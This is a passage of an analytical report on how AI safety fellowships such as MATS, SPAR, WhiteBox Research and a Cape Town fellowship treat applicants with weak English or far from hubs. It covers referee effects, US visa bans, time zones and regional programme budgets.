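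Disclosed editing seems the best value. Applicants would write their own answer in any language, use whatever tools they like to translate or correct it, and attach the first draft with a line naming the tools. Graders shouldn't see that line, because in an experiment by Isley and colleagues, five admissions staff gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after adjustment for essay quality and for whether AI had written them. Some people will fake a first draft, but they will still have to explain the argument at interview.

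Replacing essays with spoken answers may be even harder on these applicants. More than 65% of the early-career researchers from countries with low English proficiency told Amano and colleagues that they often or always had trouble explaining their work confidently in English. A programme should let applicants choose between speaking and writing. Code depends less on English, but it is weaker evidence of ability now that applicants can use coding agents.

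How much extra time is fair depends on the task. If a 90-minute task is split equally between reading, writing and thinking, then going by the survey's percentages, the moderate-proficiency group would need 29 more minutes and the low-proficiency group 36. Giving everyone two hours removes any reason for applicants to lie about their English, but it also gives fluent writers the extra half-hour and takes more time from people who have little of it. Halving the reading and the length of the answer would halve the gap and save everyone time.

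Scoring only content means giving marks for the claims, the evidence and the proposed test, and none for idiom or polish. Some jobs, particularly in policy, need good written English. A programme hiring for those jobs can score writing separately, so that weak writing doesn't lower the score for reasoning.

Human review is a poor safeguard against detector errors because people are worse than the software at recognizing AI-written text. When staff in the same experiment judged whether essays were AI-written, their AUC was 0.70. Of the essays they suspected, GPTZero classified about a third as human-written. Reviewers who know that a detector has flagged a text will probably be even more suspicious. It would be better to ignore the flags until the interview stage and then ask every finalist to explain their answers, as already happens in the 80 interviews in the invented round.

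## Applicants far from Berkeley and London

Living far from the field's offices and events puts applicants at a disadvantage even if their English is flawless. They face travel and relocation costs and visa rules, work different hours from their mentors, and miss the conversations in which people pass on feedback, references and invitations. Fellowships have largely removed the travel costs for people who win a place, since MATS and a newer fellowship in Cape Town both pay for flights and housing, but the other obstacles are harder to remove.

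Time zones interfere less with formal mentoring than with the quick questions people would ask a colleague at the next desk. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and a fellow in Manila could hold that meeting at 9 a.m., when it is 5 p.m. the previous day in Berkeley. This table shows how many hours of a nine-to-five day people in five cities share with each hub in January.

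| City | Hours shared with London | Hours shared with Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | 6 | 0 |
| Nairobi | 5 | 0 |
| São Paulo | 5 | 3 |
| Chennai | 2.5 | 0 |
| Manila | 0 | 0 |

Working hours in London and Berkeley don't overlap either, but each city has enough researchers that people there don't have to wait until morning for an answer.

### What a livestream leaves out

Many of the field's main gatherings take place in the United States or Britain. The former editor says a remote ticket usually covers the talks, which are often the easiest part to access anyway, but not the demo sessions, introductions and corridor conversations that she thinks lead to work. Attending in person requires a ticket, a fare, perhaps a visa and several days without pay, which are harder to afford on an income in a weaker currency. Travel grants help, but she finds that they are few and that students can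 use them more easily than people changing career.

She gives no figures, but Condor Camp, which began as a talent search among Brazilian university students, collected some at a camp in South Africa. It asked about 25 participants, before and after the camp, what stood in the way of their entering AI safety. The number who named a lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8, and the number who named networking fell from 11 to 9. A fall of two among so few people could easily be chance, but the camp seems to have done much more for knowledge than for contacts, even though the participants met in person. Newcomers probably make useful contacts by working with someone for weeks, because that person can then tell others what they are like to work with.

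### Who vouches for an applicant

The best available measure of an applicant's contacts is the type of referee they have. Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 could name up to two referees, and an AI model sorted the referees by type of workplace. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 49 of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation (19.6%) and 140 of the other 1,953 (7.2%).

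The 7.2% is slightly too low for a fair comparison, because it includes 412 people with no referee on record, many of whom had probably failed the first screen before MATS collected references. Excluding them raises the rate to 8.9%, as streams ranked 137 of the 1,541 people who had only other kinds of referee. Applicants with a referee from the field were still more than twice as likely to be ranked. Streams ranked only 4.4% of the 296 people with a referee from an industry outside AI, the kind of referee an accountant or a journalist would have.

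Some of this gap must reflect experience. People usually get a reference from an AI safety organisation by working there or finishing a project under one of its staff, so they have learned something relevant and already passed a selection process. Contacts could also matter. Mentors can read the references in the third stage, and they will probably trust praise from a referee they know more than the same words from a stranger in Nairobi.

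The MATS analysis can't separate these explanations. It concludes that references add little to what its other measures capture, but the model it cites uses only facts about the referees (AUC 0.629 among empirical applicants at the third stage). That model omits the central rubric, so it can't show what a referee adds to the rubric score. The analysis also says that government and AI-industry referees count against applicants, while its table shows slightly higher ranking rates for both.

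MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares fellows' mentor ratings after admission, using the one cohort (9.0) with data on both referees and ratings. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee an average of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. With groups this small, the gap would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the ratings had a standard deviation below about 0.8 points. Among the 59 fellows who also had central review scores, those scores explained 18.3% of the variation in ratings, and adding whether a fellow had an AI safety referee explained no more.

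MATS defends drawing mentors' attention to such referees by calling the flag the easiest way to gauge whether a person is already in the field. Already being in the field is a strange thing to reward in a programme for newcomers, and making the flag more prominent could widen the gap between applicants who live near a hub and everyone else.

Suppose 20% of applicants near a hub have such a referee, compared with 5% elsewhere. At the summer 2026 rates, streams would rank 9.7% of applicants near a hub and 7.8% of the others. If the more prominent flag led streams to rank 25% of the people who have it, while the total number ranked stayed at 189, the rate for people without the flag would fall to 6.5%. Streams would then rank 10.2% of applicants near a hub and 7.4% of the others, so the gap would grow from 1.9 points to 2.8 without any change in anyone's ability.

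MATS could test how much of the effect comes from contacts by hiding referees' names and employers from a random half of the streams. If those streams ranked applicants with an AI safety referee less often than the other streams did, at similar rubric scores, then mentors' recognition of referees or their employers would explain some of the effect. In the meantime, it would be safer to show mentors what a referee wrote but not where the referee works.

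### Visas

MATS arranges J-1 visas for fellows who come to Berkeley but offers no visa support for London. It tells people who have trouble getting a US visa that it can probably host them in London, which helps only those who can already stay in Britain or can get a British visa on their own.

Since 1 January 2026, many people have been unable to use the Berkeley route either. The U.S. State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* lists 19 countries, including Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe, whose nationals can't get new visitor, student or exchange visas. Another 19, including Sudan, Iran and Myanmar, are under a full ban, according to Columbia University's *Presidential Proclamation Expands List of Countries Subject to Travel Bans*. The proclamation exempts lawful permanent residents, people who already hold a visa and people whose entry serves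 the US national interest, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump expands travel bans and restrictions to 39 countries*. Dual nationals can apply with a passport from a country that isn't restricted. There is no general exception for students or researchers.

| Applicant's passport | MATS in Berkeley | MATS in London | MATS from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | J-1 visa with MATS's help | Open | If the mentor agrees |
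| Kenya, India, South Africa or the Philippines | J-1 visa with MATS's help | Must get a visa alone | If the mentor agrees |
| Nigeria, Tanzania, Sudan or Iran | Closed, barring an exemption | Must get a visa alone | If the mentor agrees |

The ban covers visitor visas too, so people in the last row can't go to a conference in Berkeley to make contacts. Programmes should check the lists before each round, because the United States has changed them more than once since June 2025.

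In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a rule that would have capped most stays by J-1 holders at four years. Legal 500's *Federal Judge Vacates DHS Rule Eliminating ‘duration Of Status’* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck it down in November and that the government is likely to appeal. The rule would have had little effect on fellows, because twelve weeks at MATS and a year's extension together last well under four years.

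### Remote, short or regional

Remote part-time programmes require no visa or travel. SPAR offered more than 130 projects for spring 2026, with mentors from organisations including Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. It doesn't require research experience and says many successful participants had none. Projects took 5 to 20 hours a week from 16 February to 16 May, or about 65 to 260 hours in total. At $3 an hour, the hypothetical graduate would give up $195 to $780 in wages to do this unpaid work. The engineer with six free hours a week could take only the lightest projects.

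SPAR can also give participants a referee at an AI safety organisation, which is associated with higher ranking rates in the MATS data. A mentor who has worked with someone for three months can act as a referee wherever that person lives. Remote participants still meet far fewer people than those who work in a shared office every day. Some part-time programmes try to make up for this by starting with a week in person. One in 2026 spent its first week in Cambridge and then ran remotely for eight to ten weeks.

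A short course in a hub lets people make many contacts quickly. But even with travel and lodging covered, the graduate would lose $600 in wages and the engineer $12,000 during a five-week course like ARENA's, if the employer allowed the absence at all. Condor Camp's survey also suggests that people learn a good deal from a short course but don't gain contacts who will help them later.

Regional programmes offer training in a city that applicants can reach. They can run at weekends, which lets people keep their jobs, and participants stay in touch afterwards because they live near each other. But most senior researchers are still elsewhere.

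| | Remote and part-time | Short course in a hub | Regional programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | None | Flights and lodging | Little, for people from the region |
| Visa | None | Needed by most people from abroad | Needed only by people from other countries |
| Time zones | Meetings at odd hours | No problem | Meetings at odd hours with distant mentors |
| Contacts | One mentor and perhaps a small team | Many people, briefly | Peers and organisers nearby, few senior researchers |
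| Keeping a job | Possible | Leave needed | Possible if it is part-time |

### What regional programmes report

WhiteBox Research, founded in Manila in August 2023, ran a free, part-time, in-person fellowship on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. It lasted about five months. Brian Tan, a co-founder, reported 53 applicants for 13 places. Applicants solved Bongard problems (puzzles in which the solver must find the rule separating two sets of pictures) and answered essay questions on two AI safety readings. They then worked on coding problems chosen to be tricky even with GPT-4, and finally had an unstructured interview.

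None of these stages required a portfolio, and the people WhiteBox accepted were 21 on average. They included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics and a master's student who had won a gold medal for chemistry research in high school. So a regional programme can find able people before they have a public record in AI safety, although an olympiad medallist would probably have found another way into the field.

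Ten of the 13 went on to the three-month research phase. WhiteBox hoped that by the end of 2024 at least one fellow would win a place on a full-time fellowship that they would not otherwise have got, and that at least four would be spending ten hours a week on AI safety. Tan's updates include these goals but not the number of fellows who met them.

Donors on the funding site Manifund gave $12,420, and the Long-Term Future Fund made two grants, one of them worth $61,460. The first cohort therefore cost at least $73,880, or about $5,700 per participant, including the cost of setting up the organisation.

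The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town is much closer in style to MATS. The local group AI Safety South Africa ran it for three months from January 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems and people, provided funding and research oversight. The fellowship paid $3,000 a month plus accommodation, workday meals and travel, according to the listing *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places. More than 1,000 people applied, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, and ten took part.

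The ten fellows came from eight countries: South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Six of those countries are outside Africa, so at most four fellows came from African countries. The fellowship accepted about 1 in 100 applicants, a lower rate than MATS. A regional programme that recruits worldwide and pays well gives people near a hub another place to apply, with the same advantages they have elsewhere.

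The cohort also illustrates the best argument for running such a programme outside the United States, since someone with only a Sudanese passport could hardly have gone to Berkeley in the same months, however talented they were. Cape Town may be becoming a small hub. PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy, plans to run its first winter cohort there from November 2026 to February 2027.

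Kenya's ILINA Program trains African researchers in AI safety and governance. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* asks donors for money to pay each junior fellow $12,000 and to send fellows to conferences. It was $79,950 short of its goal. The program says it has helped talented Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations. That may well be true, but it gives no numbers, so donors can't work out the cost of each success.

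Fellowships reserved for people in one region tend to be small. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a three-month fellowship in AI governance for four researchers who hold or are studying for a PhD at a university in Southern Africa. The rule reserves the places for people in the region but shuts out the career changers who have the most trouble elsewhere.

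India and Latin America have organisations that could host entry programmes. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports the launch in India of a network whose founders include a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. The network plans to build multilingual tests of AI models, study gender-related harms and write guidance for government purchasing. It has no trainee places yet, but it will need people to do this work. So far, at least one fellow and one mentor in the Cape Town programme have come from Singapore.

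| Programme | Applicants | Places | Pay | Cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteBox Research, Manila, 2024 | 53 | 13 | Free to attend | At least $73,880 | 10 reached the research phase |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town, 2026 | Over 1,000 | 10 | $3,000 a month plus costs | $90,000 in stipends alone | Ended in April 2026 |
| ILINA Program, Kenya | – | – | $12,000 sought for each fellow | – | Success claimed, no counts |
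| Condor Camp, South Africa | – | About 25 | – | – | About 6 building AI safety groups, 2 working on UK evaluations |

These are the programmes' own accounts. MATS warns that its survey of 123 alumni mostly reached engaged and successful ones, and the same is probably true of less formal follow-up by programmes that need to impress donors.

### The case for spending the money in hubs

People learn faster when they work among others who know more than they do. MATS says daily contact with the cohort and others in the field is a core part of its programme. It has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, while WhiteBox in spring 2024 was still looking for two to four people who could each spare 45 minutes a week that summer.

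Hubs also look better on cost. If WhiteBox had met its goal with exactly one fellow entering a programme like MATS, its funders would have spent $73,880 to add one good candidate to a pool of about 2,200. A MATS place costs slightly less, at $67,200 for the stipend and full computing allowance. If the only aim is to fill fellowships in Berkeley and London, funding another place there is probably better value.

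However, this comparison assigns no value to training the other 12 WhiteBox fellows. Four people doing ten hours a week of serious work would be worth something, and so would a local group that can teach the next cohort more cheaply. The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of hours of preparation that MATS fellows may have paid for with savings or family money before they applied, while in Manila the funders paid for some of that preparation. An extra place in Berkeley also doesn't help a Tanzanian who can't get a visa.

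When Tan's co-founders first sought money in 2023, a commenter raised the same objection and saw more value in sending people to Berkeley. They agreed that a visit was worthwhile for people who could afford it, but replied that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find it costly or hard to visit or move there, and that Manila was easier to reach. This seems right, though it is only a partial answer. Regional programmes are easiest to justify where visa rules keep people out of the hubs, where people can't leave a job or family, or where the research needs local knowledge. They are hard to justify on cost as a way of finding a few more applicants for MATS.

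### Running a regional programme

An organiser should choose the city based on who can enter without a visa, how much its working hours overlap with those of likely mentors, and whether a university will lend rooms and credibility. Cape Town's working hours overlap well with London's, and the city has the University of Cape Town. The Policy Innovation Lab at nearby Stellenbosch University has held a joint workshop with AI Safety South Africa where researchers shared their work.

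The organiser should then decide who the places are for before advertising them. A simple rule is to keep two thirds of the places for people who have lived in the region for most of the past year. Local events help to fill them. WhiteBox held an online evening on career planning with about 27 people, and four of them became fellows in its cohort of 13. It also invited every applicant to its online community, including those it rejected.

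Distant mentors are easier to recruit if local staff handle the daily questions. At 45 minutes a week, a three-month project takes a mentor about ten hours. WhiteBox suggested that, in return, fellows could fix problems in a mentor's existing project. A programme that can't find mentors could ask its fellows to apply to SPAR, and give them a room, internet, pay and a teaching assistant while they work on their SPAR projects. The fellows would then also have a referee from the field.

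A syllabus copied from Berkeley has advantages and drawbacks. WhiteBox built its research phase on a list of open problems by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who also takes MATS fellows. Tan said that WhiteBox did not expect immediately useful research and chose the problems because they teach the basics quickly. A MATS mentor can easily judge such work, and it would avoid the MATS rubric's penalty for distant experience.

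People in Manila or Nairobi gain little from their location if they work on the same problems as everyone in Berkeley. At a launch event in India, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. Some local languages describe this with a phrase that literally means "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss the emergency. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Jam Kraprayoon suggests that tests of whether AI systems help criminals should use regional knowledge of how Southeast Asia's scam centres operate. The ILINA Program asks fellows in its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* to study how governments in poorer countries can influence AI development. A regional programme could spend its first two months on shared technical skills and the rest on questions like these.

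The programme may also need to explain its subject differently. Maia Levy Daniel says in the same Brookings discussion that Spanish has no perfect translation for "AI safety" and that the debate in Latin America is mostly about bias, transparency and privacy. Someone there who cares about how AI could harm people may not realise that an advertisement written for readers of LessWrong is meant for them too.

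Pay should match a good local job in the same line of work. Paying the Berkeley rate would mean fewer places, while pay far below local wages would keep out anyone with dependants. ILINA wants to raise its stipend to the level of other fellowships. The invented graduate could live on $12,000 for 30 months, but a software engineer in Nairobi may need much of it just to replace a salary. Computing costs don't fall with local wages, because cloud providers don't charge less in poorer countries. Grace Chege, a research scholar at ILINA, told the same audience that African researchers lack computing, funding, and reliable electricity and internet access.

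The following budget is for an invented five-month programme with 12 part-time fellows. The staff costs come from WhiteBox's request for its second cohort, and the other amounts are assumptions.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staff and running costs | $87,200 |
| Pay for 12 fellows, 20 hours a week for 22 weeks at $6 an hour | $31,680 |
| Computing, $500 each | $6,000 |
| A visit to a hub for four fellows, $3,000 each | $12,000 |
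| Paid work for three fellows, six months at $1,500 a month | $27,000 |
| Total | $163,880 |

This is about $13,700 per fellow, and the whole programme costs as much as 2.4 places at MATS with the full computing allowance. The total may be slightly too high, since WhiteBox's request may already have included small stipends.

A programme that trains 12 people in a city with no jobs in the field mostly prepares them to be disappointed or to leave. Tan's goals for WhiteBox's alumni did not include a paid job in the Philippines. Evaluation contracts and remote fellowships could provide some paid work. Two people from Condor Camp in South Africa took part in evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute through a group in Cape Town, and the new network's multilingual tests could provide similar contracts. Someone from Nairobi who can get a J-1 visa could spend twelve weeks in Berkeley on a MATS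 fellowship, then do at least six months of well-paid research in Kenya through a remote extension.

Some of the best people will leave anyway. A funder who cares only about AI safety may count a fellow who moves from Manila to a London research group as a success, but WhiteBox, which also wants to build a community in Southeast Asia, loses a future teacher. An organiser who worked with Brazilian students wrote in 2023 that some people he had met were persuaded by the arguments for AI safety, emigrated for fellowships, and ended up making AI systems more capable. Programmes shouldn't try to stop people from leaving, but they can ask those who do to mentor one newcomer a year by video, and they can report separately how many alumni work in the field at home and abroad.

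Funders can also lose a regional programme by paying for it in short instalments. WhiteBox's money was due to run out in July or August 2024, and the Long-Term Future Fund approved its next grant in September. Staff covered part of that month's salaries with $2,005 from small donors. One co-founder had already left because of ill health, and the others had passed more of the work to a part-time teaching assistant who also had a job elsewhere. A two-month funding gap can end a programme with a team of three, so a funder who wants to learn whether a regional programme works should pay for two cohorts at once.
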